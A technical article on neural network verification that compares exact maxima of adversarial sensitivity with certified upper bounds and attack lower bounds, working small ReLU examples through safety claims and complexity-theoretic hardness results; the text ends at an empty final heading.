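# Exact maxima and certified bounds on the adversarial sensitivity of neural networks as safety evidence

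## The exact maximum, the certified bound and the limit they are compared with

The adversarial sensitivity of a neural network is the largest change in its output that an allowed change to its input can cause. It matters wherever the output has physical consequences, as in an aircraft or a robot arm, because sensor readings are noisy and an attacker may tamper with them. Finding the exact maximum is intractable in general, so engineers often use a certified bound instead, a number that the maximum is proved not to exceed but that may be much larger than the maximum. Whether the bound can replace the exact maximum depends on how much change the safety requirement allows, as a network small enough to check by hand shows.

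### Networks and perturbations

Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. In much of the verification literature that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, but a set of inputs can produce a great many patterns, each with its own formula.

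An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen for its effect on the output. De Alfaro illustrates the danger with a weighted sum in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). If every input with a positive weight rises by ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε, the sum rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, weights all of size 0.05 and a shift of 0.1 per pixel, the increase is almost 4. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.14.

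Any claim about perturbations needs a defined perturbation set, which is the set of changed inputs that the analysis allows. Usually, each input number may change by at most ε, independently of the others. This condition is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and the subscript means that only the largest single entry counts. For example, the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 9* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, has a photograph of a car in which every pixel may change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Other perturbation sets limit the Euclidean length of δ or the sum of its entries' sizes.

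### The maximum and its two bounds

Write x0 for the reference input and f for the output that the requirement concerns. The exact maximum is

S* = max |f(x0 + δ) − f(x0)|,

where δ ranges over all allowed changes. A requirement that involves several outputs at once fits the same form, since, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out, a few extra layers can fold the outputs into one.

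Anyone who tries an allowed input and measures the change learns something about S*, namely that it is at least that large. An attack is a program that searches for damaging inputs, and the largest change it has found so far is the attack lower bound, L. A verifier is a program that reasons about the whole perturbation set at once, and the number it proves is the certified upper bound, U. Hence

L ≤ S* ≤ U.

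The gap is U − S*, or U − L when S* is unknown. If L equals U, S* has the same value, and no exact search is needed to find it.

Take the network

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2),

with both inputs between −1 and 1 and the reference point at (0, 0), where the output is 0. At (1, 0) each unit contributes 1 and the output is 2. No allowed input does better. The sum of the two ReLUs always equals the largest of the four numbers 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1, and none of these can exceed 2 when both inputs stay between −1 and 1. So S* = 2. An attack that had tried only (0.5, 0.5) would report L = 1, which is correct as a lower bound and well below the maximum.

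Interval arithmetic, which carries a separate range of possible values for each unit through the network, proves the bound U = 4. A linear relaxation, which replaces each ReLU with a region between straight lines, proves U = 3. Both bounds are valid, but they exceed the exact maximum because neither method fully accounts for how the two units depend on the same inputs.

How far a method overestimates the exact maximum varies with the network. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) gives another two-input example, again starting from (0, 0), in which each input can move by 0.1. The exact maximum is 0.125, and a linear relaxation gives a certified bound of 0.144, which is 15 per cent too high, compared with 50 per cent in the example above. The maximum also depends on the starting point. It rises from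 0.125 to 0.2 if the starting input may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a certificate for one starting point gives little information about nearby points.

### Three limits

The limit is the largest output change that the safety requirement allows. The table compares three possible limits with the numbers for the running example.

| Limit | Interval bound, 4 | Relaxation bound, 3 | Exact maximum, 2 | Outcome |
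|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | too high to help | proves the requirement | within the limit | proved by a bound |
| 2.5 | too high to help | too high to help | within the limit | true, but not proved by these bounds |
| 1.5 | too high to help | too high to help | over the limit | false, with (1, 0) as counterexample |

If the limit is 3.5, the relaxation's bound of 3 is enough to show that the network meets it, and the exact maximum of 2 isn't needed. The bound is not enough for a limit of 2.5, which the network meets, or 1.5, which it exceeds. U lies above both limits, so someone who has only the bounds can't tell the two cases apart. An attack may show that the network exceeds the limit of 1.5 by finding (1, 0) or any other input that moves the output by more than 1.5. With the limit of 2.5, an attack will find no violation however long it runs, but its failure doesn't prove that the network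 meets the limit.

The Pennsylvania lecture has a classification example built on the same two sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Two inputs range over [0, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.4], and the task is to prove that the score of class 0 always exceeds the score of class 1. Interval arithmetic puts the first score between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between −1 and 0.4, which proves the property. When the inputs are widened to [0, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7], the ranges become 0.6 to 2.3 and −1.3 to 1.6, and the proof fails because they overlap. The property still holds, as can be shown by subtracting the second score from the first before computing any bounds. The difference is never below 0.2. A user could not tell from the overlapping ranges alone that the proof failed because of the method.

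### Soundness and completeness

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if every property it reports as holding does hold. They call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Interval arithmetic and the linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. A program that returned "unknown" for every property would also be sound, so soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful. A sound bound can still be too loose to show that a network meets the limit.

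A complete verifier can decide whether S* is within the limit of 2.5. It can also narrow down S* itself if the user repeats the query with different limits. For example, the requirement holds at 2.5, fails at 1.5, holds at 2 and fails at 1.99, so S* is between 1.99 and 2. When the yes-or-no answers are exact, finding the maximum differs from deciding a limit mostly in the number of queries needed.

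A complete verifier can still end without an answer if it runs out of time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, the developers of PyRAT describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time", but the contest sets a time limit for every question. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) sets out the 2026 scoring rules. A proof or a genuine counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

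The same division of answers appears in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017), the early paper that introduced S* to verification under the name "maximum sensitivity". It defined maximum sensitivity as the smallest number that bounds the output's deviation for every disturbance up to a given size. Earlier studies had mostly used "sensitivity" for an average over inputs, which Xiang and colleagues argued cannot support a safety claim because the average can be small even when a rare deviation is large.

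Their procedure cuts the input region into small cells, runs the network at the centre of each cell, and adds a margin to cover the rest of the cell. It returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNCERTAIN. They tested it on a network that predicts where the end of a two-jointed robot arm will be. Cells of radius 0.05 gave UNCERTAIN. They then ran 5,000 random inputs and found no unsafe output, which they rightly did not count as proof. Cells of radius 0.02 gave SAFE, so the first result was UNCERTAIN because the cells were too large, not because the network was unsafe.

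The margin is exact for a network of one layer. For several layers, Xiang and colleagues compute it one layer at a time, which gives only an upper bound. On the running example, with the whole input square as a single cell, this bound is 4. Smaller cells tighten the bound, but Liu and colleagues note that the running time scales poorly with the number of inputs, so using smaller cells, which worked for two joint angles, does not carry over to images.

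### The smallest perturbation and the Lipschitz constant

Much of the literature looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classification, rather than fixing the size of the perturbation and measuring how far the output moves. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls this smallest size the minimum adversarial distortion. Like S*, it is the solution of an exact optimisation problem, and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) solves for it with a standard exact search technique.

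Suppose the example network sounds an alarm when its output reaches 1.5. If each input may move by at most r, the exact maximum output is 2r, so the smallest perturbation that triggers the alarm has size 0.75. The relaxation proves an upper bound of 3r, which guarantees no alarm for perturbations smaller than 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4r, which guarantees no alarm only for perturbations smaller than 0.375. An attack that has found the input (0.9, 0), where the output is 1.8, shows that a perturbation of size 0.9 is enough to trigger the alarm.

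An attack gives a lower bound on the output change but an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and a certificate gives the opposite bound in each case. Readers therefore need to check which quantity a "lower bound" in a robustness paper refers to. For example, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports certified lower bounds on the smallest perturbation for ten images of handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, these were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from attacks. This is the same kind of gap as the one between L and U for output change.

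For a classifier, the relevant output is the margin, which is the score of the chosen class minus the score of a rival. Only a fall in the margin can change the decision, so the relevant maximum is one-sided. The smallest perturbation that can change the decision has the size at which the largest possible fall first equals the margin. From that size we can tell whether perturbations of any given size can reach this threshold, but not how far they can move the output beyond it. A requirement on a steering angle, for example, would need that second quantity.

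The Lipschitz constant K of a function is the smallest number such that the distance between two outputs never exceeds K times the distance between the two inputs (reviewed in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). The constant is global if the inputs may lie anywhere and local if they must lie in a given region. If the region contains the perturbation set, then S* ≤ K·ε. For classification, Weng and colleagues prove that no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by K can change the decision, where K is now the Lipschitz constant of the margin, and they extend this result to ReLU networks.

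On the running example K is 2 when the largest single change measures distance, ε is 1, and the product is exactly S*. That is a piece of luck. The network climbs at its steepest rate all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and few networks are so obliging. Consider one with a single input,

g(x) = ReLU(100x − 50) − ReLU(100x − 51).

Suppose a network's output is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.51, and stays there. Starting from x = 0, with input changes of up to ε = 1, the largest output change is 1. The Lipschitz constant K is 100, so the bound K·ε is also 100. K is exact, but the bound is loose because K is the slope of the steepest stretch, however short that stretch is. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) gives a method for finding the local constant exactly, but even an exact constant can give a bound a hundred times larger than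 the largest output change, which is the quantity that a limit on output change refers to.

In practice K is usually an upper bound too. Luo and colleagues show that the constant of a chain of functions is at most the product of their separate constants. A ReLU has constant 1, so multiplying the constants of the weight matrices gives a quick upper bound. In the running example, each of the two layers has constant 2, so the bound is 4, twice the true constant. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) attributes the slack to both the loose estimate of K and the worst-case nature of K itself. It proposes controlling the constant during training so that the method can certify the resulting network.

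The approach is useful because it takes little computation. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), a program computes one constant for each pair of classes in advance. It then certifies an output if the top class's score exceeds each other class's score by more than the pair's constant times the perturbation size.

A local constant is usually more useful than a global one because, as *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) explains, a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, and the global constant reflects only the sharp parts. In the example of g, a user who needs a guarantee only up to x = 0.4 can use a local constant of 0.

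Some published figures resemble these bounds but are not guaranteed. The CLEVER score of Weng and colleagues estimates the local constant by fitting a statistical distribution to the largest slopes found at randomly sampled inputs. It can be computed for large image classifiers that exact methods could not handle. But the samples may miss the steepest stretch, as they easily could with g. The estimate of K may then be too small, and the perturbation size reported as safe too large. The score is an estimate of a certified bound, so L ≤ S* ≤ U does not apply to it.

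## Which safety claims a bound can support and which need the maximum itself

### The threshold argument

Write T for the limit. If U is a genuine certified upper bound and U ≤ T, then

S* ≤ U ≤ T,

so the network meets the limit, as the running example did with a limit of 3.5. Knowing S* adds nothing to this claim. An engineer who spent another month of computing time on the exact maximum would come back with a smaller number and the same conclusion. The looseness of the bound doesn't matter either, so long as U stays at or below T.

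Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, call upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant "more valuable" than other approximations because they ensure that the output varies little when the input changes. This holds only if the bound is small.

The argument extends from one input to a population of inputs. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) consider the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a sound certifier proves that no perturbation up to ε changes the class. They prove that the model's accuracy cannot fall below this share under any attack within ε. The proof assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that small perturbations leave the true label unchanged. An incomplete certifier may fail to certify some robust inputs, which lowers the share but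 leaves it a valid lower bound on accuracy.

Exact maxima and certified bounds both describe change within the perturbation set that the analyst chose. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a certificate does not show that the original prediction was correct, or that nobody had already tampered with the input.

The table shows the evidence needed for other claims about sensitivity. The safety margin is T − S*, the limit minus the exact maximum. A and B are two networks with the same perturbation set and the same kind of output.

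| Claim | Sufficient evidence | Can U alone supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The change stays within T | U ≤ T | yes |
| A chain of components stays within T | a bound for each component, computed from the bound before it | yes, but the looseness builds up |
| The safety margin is at least m | U ≤ T − m | yes |
| The safety margin is exactly m | S* = T − m | no |
| The network exceeds T | L > T | no |
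| A is less sensitive than B | U for A is below L for B | no |
| Retraining lowered the sensitivity | U afterwards is below L beforehand | no |

### Chains of components

A safety case often concerns a system of several parts, and upper bounds on the parts can support a claim about the whole system without any exact maximum. For example, one network may estimate the distance to the car ahead, and a second may turn that estimate into a braking command. Suppose a verifier proves that the estimate changes by at most U1, and that the command changes by at most U2 whenever the estimate changes by at most U1. Then the command changes by at most U2 in the whole system.

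Multiplying the bounds for successive stages also multiplies their overestimates. Suppose the true maximum change is 2 metres in the estimate and 0.2 in the command per metre, so the command can move by at most 0.4. A verifier that overestimates both figures by 50% proves 3 metres and 0.3 per metre, which gives a bound of 0.9, or 2.25 times too high. With five stages, each overestimated by 50%, the bound would be about 7.6 times too high.

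Combining exact maxima for the separate parts can still overstate the maximum for the whole network, because the parts may not reach their worst cases together. Suppose one component outputs the pair (x, −x), with x between −1 and 1, and the next component adds the two numbers. Starting from x = 0, each number can move by 1, so a chained bound allows the sum to move by 2, even though the sum is always 0.

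Scaman and Virmaux analyse the same effect inside a single network. The product of the layers' exact constants equals the whole network's constant only if the direction that one layer stretches most lines up, after the activation functions, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. Usually the two don't line up. In an idealised case where the directions are random and each layer stretches one direction far more than the others, the product is too high by a factor of about π for each layer of activation functions. For a network with five linear layers, and so four layers of activation functions between them, the product is about 100 times too high. Scaman and Virmaux treat this as the most that a better method could improve on the product, and they expect less improvement in realistic networks.

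Control loops are a harder case, since the network's output at one moment helps to determine its input at the next. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) examines a verifier called Polar over four time steps of such a loop. Polar replaces the network with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the approximation error. That interval grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while the corresponding interval for the system's physics grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46, so most of the looseness came from the network.

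One remedy is to bound several steps together, which avoids adding a new overestimate at each step. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) proposed this as future work, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) confirms that it tightens the bounds but requires more computation. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) identifies scalability as the main difficulty. A chain of bounds is always valid, but a long one may therefore be too weak to use.

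### Unsafe networks and safety margins

A bound above the limit T does not show that a network is unsafe, as in the running example with a limit of 2.5. One allowed input that moves the output by more than T proves a violation, so showing that a network is unsafe doesn't require the exact maximum S* either. S* is needed only to determine how bad the violation can get.

When L ≤ T < U, neither bound settles whether the maximum exceeds T. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng and colleagues, calls the status of an input in this case "undetermined" for an incomplete verifier.

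König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, considers complete methods preferable to incomplete ones, especially in safety-critical applications. This preference matters little when a network's bound is already under the limit, because a proof from an incomplete verifier is as good as any other. A complete verifier helps only when the bound leaves the claim undetermined, and only if it finishes. König ran five complete verifiers on ordinary processors. At least one of them settled 1,913 of 2,500 questions about ReLU classifiers of handwritten digits, but only 972 of 2,500 about classifiers of small colour images.

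A claim about the safety margin depends on the size of S*, not just on which side of the limit it falls. In the running example with a limit of 3.5, the true margin is 1.5, but the bound of 3 guarantees only that the margin is at least 0.5. A designer who mistakes 0.5 for the margin itself may think that the network is close to failure.

The error can be large. Tjeng and colleagues found that, on small digit classifiers, the best certified perturbation size was less than half the largest size the network could withstand. For networks that output numbers instead of classes, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports that an optimiser finds violations at, on average, 3.4 times the certified perturbation size. Part of that gap may arise because the optimiser misses smaller violations. A designer who relies on certified margins like these may pay for a more accurate sensor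 than the system needs, but this doesn't endanger anyone.

### Rankings and retraining

Suppose an engineer has only the certified bounds for two networks and has to say which network is less sensitive. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Network | Exact maximum | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |

B has the smaller upper bound, but it is the more sensitive network. Both bounds are valid, yet they rank the networks in the wrong order because the verifier overestimates A's sensitivity by 3 and B's by only 1.

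If the sensitivity limit is 4.5, the bounds prove that B meets it but leave A undecided. The engineer can reasonably choose B, since a network with a proof may be a better choice than a less sensitive network without one. But it would be a mistake to report that B is less sensitive than A, because the bounds don't show which network has the lower maximum.

Tjeng and colleagues' results contain a real reversal. They measured adversarial error, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. The share of images on which an attack succeeds is a lower bound on adversarial error, and the share without a certificate of robustness is an upper bound. The next table compares larger and smaller classifiers of handwritten digits, all trained by the same method. The earlier intervals run from the result of a standard attack to the best certified bound before their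 work.

| Perturbation size | Network | Earlier interval | Interval from exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | larger | 2.62–4.45% | 2.73–2.74% |
| 0.1 | smaller | 4.11–5.82% | 4.38% |
| 0.3 | larger | 19.70–41.98% | 24.12–24.19% |
| 0.3 | smaller | 22.70–35.03% | 25.79% |

At 0.3, the larger network is slightly better, but the earlier certified bounds favoured the smaller one, with 35.03 per cent against 41.98. At 0.1, the earlier bounds gave the right order, but the intervals overlapped, so nobody could have relied on it. Tjeng and colleagues list "more accurate comparisons" between training methods among the benefits of complete verification, and this table supports that claim.

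A claim that retraining reduced sensitivity ranks two versions of one network, so comparing their certified bounds can mislead in the same way. Suppose the exact maximum rises from 3 to 4 during retraining while the certified bound falls from 6 to 4.5 (again, invented numbers). The new network is more sensitive, but its bound is lower because it is easier to verify. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) warns of a similar problem with the usual measure of progress, the share of inputs that a verifier certifies. That share depends on the tightness of the verifier as well as on the network. It can also drop because the developers trained the network against one kind of bound and tested it with another. If the new version only has to meet its limit, no comparison is needed, and the threshold argument applies to that version alone.

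### Using both bounds

Running an attack usually takes far less computation than an exact search, and the pair (L, U) can support many of the same claims as S*. If we know only the pair, S* could be any number from L to U, so a claim is justified if it holds for every number in that range.

The lower bound L and the upper bound U each differ from the exact maximum S* by at most U − L, and their midpoint differs from it by at most half of that. If L is 1.9 and U is 2.1, an engineer can report a maximum of 2, give or take 0.1. Exact search could give a more precise figure, but few decisions would depend on the difference.

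The pair also settles a ranking when the two intervals are disjoint. If A's upper bound is below B's lower bound, then

S*(A) ≤ U(A) < L(B) ≤ S*(B),

and A is less sensitive by at least L(B) − U(A). The same subtraction gives a guaranteed reduction from retraining.

In the invented example, suppose the attacks find both maxima. The intervals are then 2 to 5 for A and 3 to 4 for B, and they still overlap. To settle the ranking, a verifier must bring A's upper bound below B's lower bound of 3, for example to 2.8. Tightening B's upper bound would not help, and nobody needs to prove that either attack found the true maximum.

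A wide interval can be enough to rank two networks if the other network's error falls outside it. One network in Tjeng and colleagues' study has an adversarial error between 14.36 and 30.81 per cent at a perturbation size of 0.1, so it is certainly worse than another network with an error of exactly 9.74 per cent. A third network has a much narrower interval, from 4.21 to 7.21 per cent, but it can't be ranked against the smaller network because that network's error, 4.38 per cent, falls inside the interval.

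An interval that is too wide does not show which end is far from the exact value. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) reports a noticeable gap between its certificates and its attack results, and suggests that the bound may be loose or that stronger attacks may not exist yet. Both can be true at once. For one digit classifier at a perturbation size of 0.4, the attack gave an adversarial error of 39.22 per cent and the earlier certified bound was 62.49 per cent. Exact search found an error of 48.98 per cent, almost ten points above the attack result and more than thirteen below the bound.

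If the lower bound L exceeds the upper bound U, at least one of the two computations is wrong. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* checks its certificates against an optimiser to catch such errors.

### False alarms and false assurance

A false alarm occurs when an engineer treats a network as unsafe because a loose upper bound fails to prove that it meets its limit, although it does. An engineer who mistakes an attack's lower bound for an upper bound risks false assurance, which means accepting a network that exceeds its limit. In the running example, suppose the limit is 1.5. The network's output can move by 2, but the weak attack finds a change of only 1, so an engineer who took that result for the maximum would approve the network.

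Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2023), in *A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks*, compare the errors that result from using lower and upper bounds on a Lipschitz constant. A lower bound leads to false negatives, meaning that a sensitive network passes, and they regard these as more serious than false positives. But they also hold that a very loose upper bound produces so many false positives that it becomes useless, so they ask for a tight upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* instead uses "false negative" for a robust input that the verifier fails to certify, which Zhou and colleagues would count as a false positive.

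Another reason to fear false assurance more than a false alarm is that it gives no signal that anything has failed. After a false alarm, the engineer knows that the proof failed and can try a tighter verifier or a stronger attack. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) uses the slogan "an estimate of a bound is not a bound" to raise this objection to the CLEVER score, a sampled estimate of a Lipschitz constant.

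Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a highly sensitive network, which rounds each input number to one of 255 levels per unit. The slope is then zero almost everywhere. CLEVER samples only zero slopes and treats the network as constant, although a jump from one level to the next can still change the output a great deal. CLEVER is meant for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a short, steep ramp. If the ramps take up a millionth of the range of a single input, a thousand random samples have about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing them all. A user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

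*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the method is likely to escape regions where the slope is misleadingly flat, because it samples many perturbed images and works with scores that do not saturate. It accepts that layers which round their inputs remain a concern. This likelihood may be good enough for comparing research models, but it cannot replace U in the threshold argument, where a single missed ramp can make the conclusion false.

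False alarms can still cause harm. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that run a certifier on each input during use and decline to answer when certification fails. A loose certifier makes such a system reject inputs it would have handled correctly, and an attacker can provoke refusals. A needless refusal is a nuisance in a photo-sorting service, but an aircraft controller must act at every moment, so a needless refusal there can be dangerous if the fallback is worse than the network.

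## How hard the maximum is to compute or approximate

Complexity theory, which studies how running time grows with problem size, gives strong reasons to think that no fast program can always compute S*, or even a bound close to it. With such a program, loose bounds would cause little trouble.

### Finding a violation is NP-complete

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Here the input is a full description of the network and the requirement. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Checking a proposed choice takes polynomial time, but every known algorithm for finding one takes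 exponential time on the worst lists.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues presented an exact solver for ReLU networks and claimed that finding a violation is NP-complete. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and repaired gaps in both halves of the proof, though they saw no reason to doubt the claim.

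The first half shows that the problem is NP-hard by turning a 3SAT formula into a network. Each input stands for a variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A clause with entries x1, x2 and x3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3),

which is 0 if all three entries are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network adds up its m clauses, so the output reaches m exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. A polynomial-time verifier that could decide whether the output ever reaches m would therefore solve 3SAT.

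Inputs are real numbers, so three entries of 0.4 add up to more than 1 and would satisfy a clause in which no literal is true. The original proof did not fully exclude such inputs. One way to exclude them is to compute ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for each entry x, with a small constant ε, and to count the input as a violation only if every sum equals ε. A sum equals ε only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

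The other half must show that every violation has a short certificate. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and they did not show that a short violating input always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of on and off units as the certificate. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and solving a linear program finds a violating input if the pattern allows one. A linear program is a problem of satisfying linear inequalities, which computers can solve in polynomial time. In the running example with a limit of 1.5, the pattern "both on" gives the formula 2·x1, and solving the linear program gives the input (1, 0). It is a standard fact that a linear program with a solution has one with only polynomially many digits, and this fills the gap in Katz and colleagues' argument.

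This proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of on/off patterns of the ReLU units. A network with m units has up to 2^m patterns, each of which takes polynomial time to check, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if m is bounded. Only units that are on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others, called unstable neurons, add to the exponent.

Simplifying the network in other ways doesn't make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

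### Proofs of safety may have to be long

A violation always has a short proof, namely an input that anyone can run through the network, so the verification contest can require tools that report a violation to supply such an input. A proof of safety has to cover every input in the perturbation set, and no one knows a format in which such proofs are always short.

Deciding whether a network is safe is a problem in coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here, the certificate is an input that violates the safety condition. The problem is among the hardest in coNP because finding a violation is NP-complete. If every safe network had a proof of safety that a program could check in polynomial time, then NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think they are different. If they are right, then for any format of proof, the shortest proofs for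 some safe networks grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the network.

To establish that S* = 2 in the running example, an engineer has to show that the output can move by 2, which takes one input, and that it can't move by more, which in general may take a very long proof. Establishing the exact maximum is therefore at least as hard as proving the upper bound. When a quick upper bound happens to equal the result of an attack, both proofs are short, but the theory implies that this can't happen for every network.

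### Approximation within a factor

An approximate answer would often be enough. Say that a method approximates S* within a factor c if the bound it returns always satisfies

S* ≤ U ≤ c·S*.

On the running example, interval arithmetic bounds the maximum to within a factor of 2, and the linear relaxation to within a factor of 1.5. An engineer might accept a factor of 10 if it were guaranteed for every network.

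The first hardness results of this type concerned the Lipschitz constant. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Euclidean constant is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, but this did not rule out a good approximation. In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis showed that the local constant is hard to approximate when input distance is measured by either the largest absolute change or the sum of the absolute changes. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) grows more slowly than n. Under that hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the constant within a factor of order N^(1−c), for any constant c above zero, where N is the size of the network's description. For N of a million and c = 0.1, that factor is about 250,000.

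Froese, Grillo and Skutella showed in 2025 that approximating the maximum output of a ReLU network within any factor is NP-hard. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) builds on this result.

A graph has six vertices, two in each of three colours, and the problem is to decide whether three vertices of different colours are all joined to one another. This is a clique problem, which is NP-hard when the number of colours can grow. The network has one input per colour. The vertices are numbered 1 and 2 for the first colour, 4 and 8 for the second, and 13 and 21 for the third. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so the sum identifies the pair.

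For each vertex, three ReLU units produce a narrow spike of height 1 at the vertex's number, so setting the first input to 2 selects the vertex numbered 2. For each edge, three more units produce a spike of height 1 wherever the two inputs add up to the sum of the edge's two vertex numbers. An edge between 2 and 8, for example, gives a spike along the line x1 + x2 = 10. The output is the sum of all the spikes, and it can reach 6, three for the colours and three for the pairs, only if the graph contains the clique. Otherwise, at least one spike is missing at every input and the output is at most 5.

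Subtracting 5 and applying one more ReLU makes the maximum 1 if the clique exists and 0 if it doesn't. The output at the reference point (0, 0, 0) is 0, so S* is also either 1 or 0 when the perturbation set is a box large enough to contain all the spikes. A method that is accurate within a factor c must return 0 when S* = 0, because c times 0 is 0, and at least 1 when S* = 1. So we can tell from its output whether the clique exists, no matter how large c is.

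This argument depends on the second hidden layer that the last ReLU adds. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere, but the problem is NP-hard with two. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any factor is then also NP-hard, because a function has a Lipschitz constant of zero only if it is constant.

The smallest perturbation is no easier to approximate. Suppose an alarm goes off when the output, with 5 subtracted but without the last ReLU, rises above 0. Adding a term ReLU(x1 − H), with H very large, ensures that some input always triggers the alarm. If the clique exists, a perturbation that reaches the right spikes is enough to trigger it. If the clique doesn't exist, the smallest perturbation that triggers the alarm is larger than H. Since H can be as large as we like, an approximation within any fixed factor would again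 let us determine whether the clique exists.

### Additive error

The argument depends on the difference between zero and nonzero, which may seem irrelevant to safety. An engineer with a limit of 2.5 doesn't need a bound that is accurate within a factor of 10 when S* is a billionth. A bound that is never more than 0.1 above S* would be much more useful, and the hardness of approximating S* within every factor doesn't by itself rule out such a bound.

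The construction by Froese and colleagues also implies that approximating the maximum to within an additive error below 0.5 is hard, though they state no theorem about additive error. The output of the clique network with the last ReLU always lies between 0 and 1, and its maximum is either 0 or 1. Even a method with this loose a guarantee could therefore tell the two cases apart, so it can't run in polynomial time on all such networks unless P = NP.

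The networks in the clique construction, however, are steep relative to the perturbation set. A vertex's spike is a quarter of a unit wide, and an edge's spike covers half a unit of the sum of its two inputs, while the perturbation set is a box whose side grows with the cube of the number of vertices. If a network's output can change only slowly across the perturbation set, testing a grid of points approximates the maximum to any additive accuracy, as in the cell method of Xiang and colleagues, but the number of grid points is exponential in the number of network inputs. The clique construction leaves open whether a polynomial-time method could guarantee a small additive error for such networks when they have many inputs.

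### What a fast verifier cannot promise

Sound bounds take little computation. Interval arithmetic needs roughly the work of running the network twice, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants needs one matrix computation per layer. Both bounds are valid on every network. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within a factor of 2, or even 1,000, of the true maximum on every network. A developer who needs that guarantee has to use a method without a polynomial limit on its running time, such as a complete verifier.

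The theorem doesn't imply that any particular bound is loose. If L is close to U on some network, the bound is tight for that network, even if it is loose for others. This is a good reason to report L beside U, because together they show how tight the bound is for a given network, which no general theorem can do.

### Networks with few inputs

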